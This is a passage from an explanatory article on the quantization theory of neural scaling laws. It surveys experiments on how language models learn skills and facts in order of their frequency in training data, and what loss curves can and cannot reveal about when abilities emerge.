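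Michaud and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped sharply. The drops came roughly in order of the subtasks' frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly along a power law. The same pattern appeared when they varied the network's width or the amount of training data, and each subtask had a rough scale below which the network didn't learn it. The results for width were noisier, and Michaud and colleagues suspect that the random starting parameters influence which subtasks a small network learns.

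The researchers built the separate subtasks and the power law into the task, so this result can't show that language has the same structure. But under ordinary training, the networks learned each subtask abruptly and learned the common ones first. The theory had assumed both behaviors, and the researchers did not build either into the experiment.

The predictions of timing were less accurate. Michaud and colleagues counted a subtask as learned once its loss fell below 0.1 bits, and expected the number of steps needed to learn it to be proportional to $1/p$. The measured relationship was closer to $1/p^{0.81}$. The rarest subtask is about 6,000 times rarer than the most common one, so a forecast that used $1/p$ to extrapolate from the most common subtask to the rarest would give about five times the actual number of steps.

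The loss also fell faster with training steps than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29. The shorter learning times explain part of this, but they would raise the exponent only to about 0.35. Another part probably comes from the task being finite. The derivation assumes an endless series of ever rarer quanta, but this task has only 500, so the loss has to drop faster as the network approaches the last of them.

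The exponent for parameters was below $\alpha$ for small values of $\alpha$ and above it for large ones. When $\alpha$ was small, the exponent for data was well above the prediction, but the number of subtasks learned still grew roughly as $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ if the researchers included those learned after the average loss reached its minimum. They normally stopped training at that minimum, which cut off some of the rarer subtasks. So the rule for how much data is needed to learn a subtask was roughly accurate even where the loss exponent derived from it was not. In Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments on TinyStories, by contrast, the predicted loss exponent was accurate but the predicted threshold was somewhat off.

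### Predicting the curve of each skill

Michaud and colleagues assumed that skills appear abruptly, without deriving this from how networks train. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived this behavior for a simplified network. They gave the network the correct parity function for every skill in advance, so it only has to learn how strongly to use each one. The strength of skill $k$ is the product $a_k b_k$ of two parameters, which imitates a two-layer network.

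The product causes the delay. In gradient descent, the rate at which $a_k$ changes is proportional to $b_k$, and vice versa. When both start close to zero, both change slowly, but each increase speeds up the other. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast this with a model that has a single parameter per skill, in which every skill starts to improve immediately and at its fastest rate. With two parameters, the strength $r_k$, measured from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete), follows an S-curve:

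$$r_k(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{r_0} - 1\right)e^{-\lambda p_k t}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the small starting strength and $\lambda$ collects the learning rate and other constants. The strength reaches one half at

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/r_0 - 1)}{\lambda p_k}$$

which is proportional to $1/p_k$, as Michaud and colleagues had assumed. If $r_0$ is 0.001, a skill goes from 10% to 90% of full strength while the training time roughly doubles. That is much sharper than in the kernel regression example, where the same change took nine times as many examples.

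A real network has to discover the parity functions as well, so the model needs calibration. Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single skill and fitted one number each for training time, data and network size. Learning took 22 times as long as it would with the function built in, required about 800 examples and used about 4 hidden units. They used these numbers to predict the learning curves of five skills that a network learns together, with frequencies proportional to $k^{-1.6}$. The predictions matched the observed onsets well for all three resources.

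For data, the 800 examples play the role of $\tau$. The most common of the five skills makes up 59% of the data, so the network should have learned it fully by about 1,350 examples. The fifth makes up 4.5%, so the network should have learned it by about 17,700. This is the kind of forecast a theory of onset ought to make, because it was calibrated on a network that had not been trained on the other four skills.

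This is a fairly easy test, though. The fifth skill is only 13 times rarer than the first, and all five are equally hard, since each involves finding three bits out of 32. A threshold measured on one skill of a language model would probably not carry over to the others so easily. The predictions were also more accurate for when a skill appeared than for the shape of its learning curve. Real networks took longer than predicted to perfect a skill after it appeared. When they had few examples of a skill, they learned less of it than predicted, perhaps because they treated those examples as noise. In some runs, a network with few hidden units learned a rare skill but not a more common one.

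Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of network used in current language models, on five skills with frequencies proportional to $k^{-1.9}$. They defined onset as the point where a skill reached 5% of its full strength. Averaged over five runs, the onset times were proportional to $k^{1.9}$, and therefore inversely proportional to the skills' frequencies, $p_k$.

### Learning one skill after another

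In the solvable model, each skill improves at its own pace, unaffected by the others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found that this can fail even for two unrelated parity tasks. They trained a small network on both tasks, with one ten times rarer than the other. Under that model, the rare task should have taken ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long. The network made little progress on the rare task until it had finished learning the common one, and then improved quickly, a pattern they call the domino effect.

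This happens because of the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a task with a tenth of the examples progresses at about a tenth of the speed. Liu and colleagues used Adam, a common optimizer that rescales the changes so that even small gradients produce sizable steps. They explain the effect with an extreme version, in which every parameter moves by the same fixed amount and only the direction depends on the gradient. While the common task has a large gradient, it determines the direction of nearly every parameter. Once the network has learned that task, the task's gradient vanishes. The rare task then determines the directions and progresses at full speed, however rare it is.

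They summarize this in an equation for the share $u_i$ of skill $i$ that a network has yet to learn:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + w}$$

The numerator alone would give ordinary gradient descent, with learning times proportional to $1/p_i$. The sum in the denominator shrinks as the network finishes learning the common skills, which speeds up learning of the rest. The constant $w$ represents steps lost to noise, and $\eta$ is the learning speed. If $w$ is zero and each skill is far rarer than the one before, the network learns the skills one at a time and each takes the same time. The onset of the $k$-th skill is then proportional to $k$ rather than to $k^{1+\alpha}$.

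This probably explains the timing Michaud and colleagues observed, since they also used Adam. In their main experiment $p_k$ was proportional to $k^{-1.4}$, so an onset proportional to $k$ would be proportional to $1/p^{0.71}$. They measured an exponent of 0.81, which is between 0.71 and the 1 they had expected. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with several settings of Adam, the loss exponents for the best-performing settings also tended to fall between the two theories' predictions.

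For a forecaster, the main change is that a skill's onset depends on the number of more common skills as well as on its own frequency. Adding common skills to the training data would therefore delay a rare one even if its own frequency stayed the same. If both theories predict the same onset for the first quantum, their predictions for the $k$-th differ by a factor of $k^\alpha$. For the language skill used on one token in a billion, that factor is about 3.6 if $\alpha$ is 0.076, and about 140 if $\alpha$ is 0.34.

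Liu and colleagues point out that strict sequential learning predicts equal exponents for parameters and training steps. In Chinchilla, a well-known study of language-model scaling, the parameter exponent was about 0.34, so sequential learning predicts 0.34 for steps, while the quantum model predicts 0.25. The original fit gave a step exponent of 0.28, and a later reanalysis gave 0.37. The evidence so far leans toward sequential learning, but two fits to the same data that differ this much don't settle the question.

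They also simulated networks with more skills than parameters. The skills then can't all have separate directions of change in the network, so improving one affects others. Some skills got better and later worse, and some never appeared or ended up worse than random guessing because a more common skill pushed the parameters the opposite way. The original theory doesn't allow for this, because in it every quantum appears once there are enough parameters, data and training. In another of these simulations, with frequencies proportional to $1/k$, the parameter exponent was 0.34, while the quantum model predicts zero. If skills in language models overlap in this way, one can't safely infer $\alpha$ from the loss curve.

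### Prerequisites

The skills so far have been independent of one another. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) changed the parity task so that some skills build on others. Each of four subtasks uses its own four of the 64 task bits, and several control bits can be on at once. When all four control bits are on, the answer is the parity of the four subtasks' 16 bits combined. This composite task is extremely hard to learn directly, because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose 4.

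Of 40 networks trained on a mix of the four simple subtasks and the composite one in equal shares, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

The networks learned the composite task only from the mix, where it made up a fifth of the data, and not from the narrow training set, where it made up all of it. This is close to the opposite of what frequency predicts. It probably happens because a network trained on the mix first learns the four simple parities and then only has to combine four numbers instead of 16 bits. Networks with two hidden layers, which can do this in two stages, learned the composite task much faster than networks with one, and somewhat more reliably (27 successes against 19).

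The formula $D = \tau/p$ can fail badly if $\tau$ is treated as a fixed property of a skill. For the composite task, $\tau$ was moderate for a network that had learned the components and too large to measure for one that hadn't. The 13 failures in the mix also show that having the components doesn't guarantee success within a given amount of training. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call the task "fairly contrived" and don't claim that effects this strong are common in practice. They note that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text.

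Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, put prerequisites into the theory itself. In their version, the time a network takes to learn a skill $q$ is

$$T_q \propto \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q}$$

where $\kappa_q$ is the conditional complexity, a measure of how hard the skill is given what the network has already learned. In the composite parity task, $\kappa$ would drop sharply once the network had the four components. When all skills are equally complex and independent, the formula reduces to frequency alone. Minniti and colleagues checked this case on 64 independent parity tasks of two bits each. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the networks learned the tasks in exact order of frequency. That is a strong relationship, but it also suggests that frequency doesn't give the exact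 order even under conditions designed to favor it.

In another experiment they arranged tasks in pairs, with the answer to each "child" task depending on the answer to its "parent". When the training data contained 1.1 times as many questions about children as about parents, the networks learned the parents first. When it contained five times as many, they learned most of the children first, apparently by finding a way to answer them without using the parent. The mix of training data can therefore change which of two skills appears first and whether one is a prerequisite for the other.

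The loss on a composite skill can also drop more than once. When a task combined two parities that a network learned at different times, the loss on that task fell to an intermediate level, stayed there, and then fell again. The chosen threshold determines which drop counts as the onset.

Minniti and colleagues also consider what happens if rarer skills need more examples, with $\tau$ growing as $k^\delta$. The data needed for the $k$-th skill is then proportional to $k^{1+\alpha+\delta}$, and the data exponent falls to $\alpha/(1+\alpha+\delta)$. In that case, using a single $\tau$ for all skills would make forecasts for rare ones too early. This seems quite likely for language, where many rare skills are presumably also complicated. Their scaling experiments kept $\delta$ at zero. The fitted parameter exponents were within 6% of the predictions, but the data exponents differed by up to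 27% and were sensitive to which part of the curve the fits included.

$\kappa$ is hard to measure before training. For artificial tasks, the researchers know the components because they built them. The closest they came to a language task was training a small transformer to write numbers in English words, and there they estimated both frequency and complexity from the training run. The components it learned later tended to be less frequent, which agrees with the theory, but the onsets were already known when the researchers made these estimates.

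Hierarchy may also break the link between use frequencies and the loss curve. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) used data from artificial grammars, whose rules expand each symbol into a string of lower-level symbols, over several levels. They assume a network learns a rule once the training set is large enough to reveal the correlations the rule produces. If there are $v$ symbols, $m$ equally common expansions of each and $L$ levels, a network that classifies the strings needs about $vm^L$ examples to learn all the rules. With 10 symbols and 5 expansions of each, that is about 1,250 examples for three levels and 6,250 for four.

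Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart then gave the rules power-law frequencies. For classification, those frequencies set the exponent of the learning curve, much as in Hutter's model. For next-token prediction, they had no effect on the exponent, which depended only on the hierarchical structure. If text resembles these grammars, a forecaster can't infer from a language model's loss exponent how quickly frequencies fall from common skills to rare ones, and would have to measure the frequency of each skill directly.

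## Testing the skill-frequency theory on real language models

After the parity task, Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of quanta in existing language models. They used seven models from the Pythia family, all trained on about 300 billion tokens from a public text collection called The Pile. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that convert tokens to numbers and back. The researchers recorded each model's loss on about 10 million tokens of text held back from training.

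### Loss on single tokens

In the simplest version of the theory, the losses on single tokens should pile up at two values, $b$ and $a$. In the Pythia models, losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, which fits the theory. But there was no second peak. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, where the model had given the right token a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000. (The lack of a second peak rules out only the simplest version. If the loss before learning differs from one quantum to another, the unlearned tokens would spread out.)

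Michaud and colleagues also tracked the loss on individual tokens from the smallest model to the largest. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply between one model and the next, but on most it improved at several different sizes. They borrow terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. If the theory is right, most tokens in ordinary text are polygenic, whereas every example in the parity task was monogenic.

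The sharp drops are weak evidence for discrete skills. Neighboring models in the series differ in size by a factor of about 2.6 on average, so an improvement spread over a doubling of size could look instantaneous. Each size was also trained only once. Among 10 million tokens, some will show a sudden drop because one model happened to learn something that the next smaller one missed. Michaud and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest training several seeds at each size. If the loss on a token fell smoothly once averaged over seeds, the apparent jump could be noise. Onset varied considerably between seeds in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, which supports this concern.

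### Grouping tokens by the skill behind them

To find individual quanta, Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by which parts of the network seemed to produce the prediction. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss, which lists how much a slight change in each parameter would change the loss on that token. Tokens that rely on the same part of the network should have gradients that point in similar directions, so they measured the angle between every pair of gradients. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the tokens into a chosen number of groups.

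This takes a lot of computing, so they applied it only to the smallest model (usually called the 70-million-parameter model, after its total parameter count) and to 10,000 tokens. They picked tokens that the model predicted with a probability above 90%, because a skill the model lacks can't show up in its gradients. They also left out tokens the model could get right by copying a phrase from earlier in the same text. Such tokens are very common, and the method had trouble grouping them.

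Many, but not all, of the 400 groups made sense. One group contained many different numbers, each continuing a numbered sequence. Most groups contained only one predicted token, but the model usually seemed to predict it for the same reason each time. When the researchers applied the method to a model trained on TinyStories, one group was "time" after "Once upon a", another was the comma after phrases such as "One day", and a third was nouns that the story had already mentioned.

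These groups are evidence that the model uses some of the same mechanisms to predict different tokens. They are weaker evidence that those mechanisms divide into natural units. Predicting "time" after "Once upon a" requires only one memorized phrase, while picking the right noun from earlier in a story looks like a broad ability that may well have parts. Since the researchers chose the number of groups, the method can't determine how many skills the model has.

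The theory does predict the sizes of the groups, however. The average loss of the first six Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083. (Michaud and colleagues left out the largest model, which didn't fit the trend.) So the size of the $k$-th largest group should be proportional to $k^{-1.083}$. Between the 100th and the 1,000th group, they measured an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more. They describe the result as very roughly compatible with the theory.

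An uncertainty of 0.2 allows values of $\alpha$ from 0.04 to 0.44. This range includes both the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured and the 0.34 from Chinchilla, so we can't use the group sizes to choose between them. A skill used on one token in a billion would rank about 20-millionth in frequency if $\alpha$ were 0.04 and about 850,000th if it were 0.44, and the number of parameters a model needs to learn that skill would differ by a factor of more than 20.

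The uncertainty is probably larger than 0.2. When Michaud and colleagues tried the method on the parity task, where they knew the true exponent was −1.4, they got about −1.1. If the method were off by the same amount in the same direction for language, the true exponent would be about −1.5, well away from the expected −1.08. The error may be different for language, but this is the only available check on a trained network with known frequencies, and it gives little reason for confidence in the agreement.

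Even an accurate measurement of this kind would cover only skills the model already has, because the researchers selected tokens it predicted well. A forecast needs the frequencies of skills the model hasn't learned yet. Michaud and colleagues suggest predicting a future capability by estimating how often it would help in the training text, but they didn't try this with any of their groups.

### Comparing the exponents

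Another test requires no knowledge of individual skills. The theory ties the exponents for data and training steps to the exponent for parameters, through $\alpha_D = \alpha_S = \alpha_N/(1+\alpha_N)$. The Chinchilla exponents come from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who fitted the loss with a formula that has a floor, a term for parameters and a term for data:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.339}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.285}}$$

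*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted the same formula to 240 of the original data points and got noticeably different values. For comparison, Michaud and colleagues found step exponents between 0.037 and 0.06 from the loss curves of individual Pythia training runs.

| Data | Parameter exponent | Predicted exponent for data or steps | Measured exponent for data or steps |
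|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Pythia | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 |

The predicted data exponent of 0.26 is fairly close to the original Chinchilla fit but not to the refit, which gives 0.37. Uncertainty in the fit probably doesn't explain this gap. The refitted parameter exponent has a standard error of 0.02, and moving it by two standard errors in either direction changes the prediction only to 0.24 or 0.28. The coefficient of the data term is much less certain (2,085, with a standard error of 1,293), but at 10 billion tokens, a shift of 0.02 to 0.04 in the data exponent would offset an error of that size. Over a hundredfold increase in data, an exponent of 0.26 shrinks the data term by a factor of 3.3, while an exponent of 0.37 shrinks it by a factor of 5.5.

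The refit is closer to the equal exponents of strictly sequential learning. Pythia supports neither theory, since its step exponents are lower than both predictions. There are two reasons to discount the Pythia result, though. The theory's step exponent applies to a model with plenty of room for more quanta, and a small model that is running out of room would improve more slowly. Also, a copy saved partway through a long run tends to be worse than a model whose training was planned to end at that point. The other published exponents were too messy to decide the matter, but in most of the results from Rosenfeld and colleagues, the data exponent was below the parameter exponent, as the theory requires.

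Chinchilla's formula also differs from the theory in how it combines parameters and data. It adds a separate term for each, so more of either always helps. In the quantum model, only the scarcer resource limits how many quanta a network learns, so more of the other makes no difference. *Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's formula with one that couples the two resources. On one large set of training runs, the coupled formula's errors were about a third as large for bigger models and less than half as large for bigger datasets, but barely smaller for the most distant predictions. If the additive formula is wrong, the exponents people get from it may not be the ones the theory describes, though this comparison doesn't test whether networks learn quanta.

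### Whether the jumps are real

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the sudden jumps reported for language models come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a four-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 30% of the time gives a correct answer less than 1% of the time. At 60% per token, it scores 13%, and at 90%, it scores 66%. The probability per token rises in even steps, but the score makes the ability seem to appear late and suddenly. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that when the three researchers re-examined addition using a measure that gives partial credit, they found that larger models got more and more of the digits right.

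The three-digit addition scores from the first section illustrate this. If the negative logarithm of accuracy follows a power law, the curve through the scores of the smallest and largest models gives 10% at 13 billion parameters. The actual score was 8%. Three models can't establish a power law, but explaining these scores doesn't require assuming a jump.

The late onset still matters despite this criticism. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo don't object to all-or-nothing measures as such. Someone who needs correct sums has little use for answers with two digits out of three right. If a smoother measure makes the onset predictable, it helps forecasting.

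Some jumps remain even when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, tested models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. It measured accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. On all three measures, performance improved sharply only once the model's training loss had fallen below a certain value. Multiplying probabilities over a long answer can't explain this, since the model only has to choose an option. But a question may still require several abilities, such as finding the right answer and giving it as a letter. If the chance of doing each improves smoothly, the product of those chances can still stay low for a long time and then rise.

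Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accepted that some real discontinuities might exist and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the split between successful and unsuccessful seeds as one discontinuity that remains under continuous measures.

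Defenders of the quantum model can also accept all of the smooth curves. Suppose that the loss on a token is 4 and that five quanta each lower it by 0.8. If models learn these quanta at five different sizes, the loss falls in five small steps, but a researcher with only seven models would see a smooth decline. On this view, the smooth curves for tokens and tasks are made up of small jumps, just as the curve for average loss is.

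This reply is hard to test because it can explain almost any result. It classes tokens with sharp curves as monogenic and tokens with smooth curves as polygenic, but nobody can determine in advance which tokens are which. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues called the idea that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption", and they acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. In a January 2026 essay reassessing the theory, Michaud worried that the reply adds epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to their model of the planets to make it fit observations.

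### What a smooth loss curve can't reveal

The exponent of the loss curve can't settle whether skills are discrete, because gradual learning can produce the same exponent. Let $g(x)$ be the share of a skill that a model still lacks after $x$ relevant examples. A training set of $D$ tokens contains about $Dp_k$ examples of skill $k$, so the reducible loss is proportional to

$$\sum_k p_k\, g(Dp_k)$$

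In the quantum model, $g$ is 1 below the threshold $\tau$ and 0 above it. But when the frequencies $p_k$ are proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the sum falls as $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$ for a wide range of functions. $g$ only has to fall steadily from 1 to 0, with the error on each skill eventually falling faster than the total loss. For example, if $g(x) = 1/(1 + x/\tau)$, learning is very gradual, and a model needs 81 times as much data to learn 90% of a skill as to learn 10% of it. The total loss still falls with the same exponent as if the model learned each skill abruptly. The exponent therefore depends on how quickly frequencies fall from common skills to rare ones, and not on how abruptly a model learns any of them.

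The loss curve is also uninformative about whether a model has learned a particular skill at all. The theory assumes that networks learn the quanta strictly in order, with no gaps. Michaud's 2026 essay considers what happens if a network misses one quantum in every $M$. Suppose it never learns quantum $M$, quantum $2M$, quantum $3M$ and so on. The combined frequency of all the missing quanta is $M^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss after the network has reached the $n$-th quantum is

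$$L(n) = \left[a + (b-a)M^{-(1+\alpha)}\right] + \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right) C n^{-\alpha}$$

where $a$, $b$ and $C$ are the same as before. The exponent hasn't changed. The constant in front of the power law is slightly smaller, and the floor is higher. With $\alpha = 0.34$ and $M = 10$, the network misses a tenth of all skills, yet the floor rises by less than 5% of the difference between $b$ and $a$.

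Researchers wouldn't notice such a change, because they don't know the true floor and estimate it from the same loss curve. The two Chinchilla fits estimate the floor at 1.69 and 1.82. A model could therefore lack a whole set of skills, including some that matter for safety, and its loss would still follow a power law with the same exponent.

### Looking for steps inside the loss

If most tokens are polygenic, it makes sense to look for discrete skills by breaking down the loss on each token. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) describes a way to do this. Each training step moves all the parameters at once, and this movement is the sum of movements in many perpendicular directions. The method estimates how much of the change in a token's loss comes from each direction. This is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction times the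 distance moved, with a correction for curvature. If a token benefits from two skills that involve different directions, its loss may have a separate sharp drop along each direction, and these drops blur together in the total loss.

They chose the directions in parameter space in which the loss curved most sharply at successive points in training. For each direction, they then grouped tokens whose losses changed at similar times.

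The first test used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but not the digits that need a carry from those that don't. Carries made up only 51% of the group where they were most common. Splitting the loss by individual parameters raised that share to 79%, and splitting it along the chosen directions raised it to 97%. So the network learned something about carrying at a distinct time, which neither the average loss nor the loss on single tokens had revealed.

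They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they examined, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group, for example, consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In some directions, one group got better while another got somewhat worse, much as skills did in Liu and colleagues' simulations of networks with more skills than parameters.

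Kangaslahti and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that a smooth loss curve in a language model can hide separate learning events, but they don't show that those events are discrete. They date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve bends most sharply. A gradual curve also has such a moment, so they can date a change this way without testing whether it was abrupt. In the addition experiment, about 36% of the groups had their sharpest bend after the average loss had flattened out, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. This shows that learning continued after the average loss flattened, but not that it happened in jumps. For each direction, the researchers also discarded the tokens whose loss rose overall, about half of the tokens in both experiments.

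They also didn't test whether common skills came before rare ones. The method finds skills using many copies of the model saved during a finished training run, so it can't predict when a skill will appear in an untrained model. In its present form, it also requires too much computing to apply to large models.

Minniti and colleagues tried to recover the quanta of an entire network, their transformer that writes numbers in English words. The network learned from 300 examples with up to six digits. At each saved point in training, the researchers estimated how much the latest update had helped each prediction. They then explained these gains with as few units as possible. Each unit either applied to a prediction or didn't, and had its own timeline of progress. They stopped adding units when the next one would have explained less than 3% of the gains, which left 13 units.

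Three of the 13 units made nearly all their progress before the first saved copy. The other ten did so in separate bands between about 250 and 1,500 training steps. The method did not require progress to be concentrated in this way, so the result gives some support to discrete learning. The researchers then built a new network from the units, with about a third of the original's parameters, and its top choice matched the original's on 84.7% of predictions.

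However, the analysis required each unit to be used either fully or not at all. The number of units also depends on the stopping rule, and a finer version of the analysis had 22. So this experiment shows that quanta can describe much of what a small network does, but the network didn't necessarily learn 13 things. Number naming also suits this kind of description because a short list of words and rules covers the whole task. Minniti and colleagues say they have not yet tested their framework on natural language or large language models, and that complex skills may develop gradually out of many partly learned routines.

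### A weaker version that can fail

In his January 2026 essay, Michaud judged that no clean experiment could falsify the quanta hypothesis. That seems right for the hypothesis as a whole, because each failed prediction has a reasonable explanation that leaves the hypothesis intact. If a curve is smooth, the token may be polygenic. If the exponents don't match, the optimizer may have sped up the learning of rare skills, or the fitted formula may be wrong. If a network learns a rare skill before a common one, the common skill may have had a prerequisite. Experiments on artificial tasks independently support several of these explanations. But if researchers can invoke any of them after seeing the results, the hypothesis makes few firm predictions about language models.

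One can drop the claim that skills are discrete and still hold that text draws on a long tail of skills and that models learn the rarer ones later. This weaker theory still gives a formula for onset. In the example of gradual learning above, a model has learned half of a skill once $D = \tau/p$, which is where the original theory puts the jump. The choice of threshold then matters much more, because a model needs 81 times as much data to learn 90% of a skill as to learn 10% of it. But if two skills are equally hard and one is ten times rarer, the rarer one should still reach any given threshold after about ten times as much data, at least if learning one doesn't affect the other.

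Researchers can test that prediction, and possibly find it wrong, on a single pair of skills, without using the average loss or a complete list of quanta. The two skills must be similar in difficulty, and someone must be able to count their uses in the training text. Uses of the ability to continue a numbered list would be hard to count, because many other parts of a text might draw on the same ability. Single facts are much easier to count, since a fact such as a person's place of birth either appears in a document or doesn't.

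## Facts and how often the training text states them

A program can estimate how often the training text states a fact by counting the passages that contain both names in the fact, such as Dante and Florence. If $D = \tau/p$ fails for facts, it is unlikely to work for skills whose occurrences are harder to count.

### Accuracy and the number of relevant documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the main name in a trivia question and the name in its answer. They then tested language models on those questions without giving them any text to consult. BLOOM's accuracy, at 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000.

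Models seem to do worse on rare questions because they were trained on fewer relevant documents, not simply because the questions are harder. People given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents and barely changed on those with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong.

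These results support the claim that models learn common facts first, but they don't show a threshold. If every fact needed the same number of exposures, accuracy would jump at that number, but it rose by 30 points over a thousandfold range. Errors in the counts probably explain part of this gradual rise, since only 33% of a sample of 300 "relevant" documents contained enough information to answer the question. Facts probably also differ in how many exposures they need.

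Accuracy also depends on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as one with 560 million parameters. On rare facts, accuracy improved so slowly with size that, by extrapolation, a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well. That figure is a long extrapolation from 2022 models, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still describes failures on rare knowledge as persistent.

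The counts for different training collections had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so forecasters can use a public collection to get a reasonable idea of which facts are rare in a private one.

### Having enough room is not sufficient

A small model might miss rare facts because it has no room to store them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured storage capacity by training models on artificial facts whose information content they knew. The models could store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, they estimated, a 7-billion-parameter model would have room for more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter. If storage were the only limit, the number of facts a model knows would grow in proportion to its size.

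Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that this stops being true once the facts compete with ordinary text. They invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and varied the wording each time a biography appeared. They mixed the biographies with web pages and trained models with the Pythia design from scratch on the mixture. They counted a fact as learned if the model could exactly complete a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

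The table shows results for a 70-million-parameter model, averaged over three seeds except in the last row. Dataset size and training length determine the first two columns of numbers.

| Share of training text that was biographies | Appearances of each biography per billion tokens | Total appearances | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 8 | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 9 | 300 | 7.3% |
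| 35% | 11 | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 13 | 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 14 | 450 | 58.1% |
| 20%, trained 16 times as long | 6 | about 3,000 | near zero |

According to $D = \tau/p$, halving the frequency should double the training needed. When biographies made up 40% of the text, the model reached 40% accuracy after 400 appearances (random guessing would score 0.44%). At 20%, it should have reached the same accuracy after 64 billion tokens, but it had still learned almost nothing after 512 billion. When biographies made up more than 40% of the text, the required training grew in inverse proportion to frequency, as the formula predicts. Below 40%, it grew exponentially or faster as frequency fell.

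Lack of space can't explain the failure. Each person's five attributes contain about 46 bits of information, so all 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits. At a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, the model would need only about a tenth of its parameters to store them.

The same jump appeared as model size increased. At a fixed share of biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to some size and then rose above 60%. The jump also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause it.

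A model's accuracy on facts can rise very sharply with how often its training text states them. A 410-million-parameter model learned essentially nothing from 1.28 million biographies that made up 20% of its training text. When Gu and colleagues cut the set to 720,000 biographies and repeated each more often to keep the 20% share, accuracy rose to 40%. With 800,000 biographies, accuracy was only 1%, although each person appeared just a tenth less often than with 720,000.

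### A threshold derived from the loss curve

Gu and colleagues explain these jumps with an argument about how a model should spend limited capacity. Suppose a model can store $M$ bits, and its loss on web text follows the usual power law, $C + A M^{-\alpha}$. Using one more bit for web text then lowers the loss by about $\alpha A M^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Using that bit to store part of a fact lowers the loss in proportion to $f$, the frequency with which the fact comes up. A model that minimizes its total loss should store the fact only if this is the larger gain, which requires a frequency of at least

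$$f_{\text{min}} \propto M^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

When a fact is too rare in the training text, further training doesn't help, because the model does better using its capacity for web text. As the model grows, the gain from using more capacity for web text shrinks until the fact is worth storing. The biographies all appeared equally often, so they became worth storing at about the same model size.

The quantum model has the same relation between frequency and size. But Gu and colleagues don't need to assume that web text consists of discrete skills, and they take $\alpha$ from a loss curve that anyone can measure. This is a rare case in which the scaling exponent gives specific information about onset.

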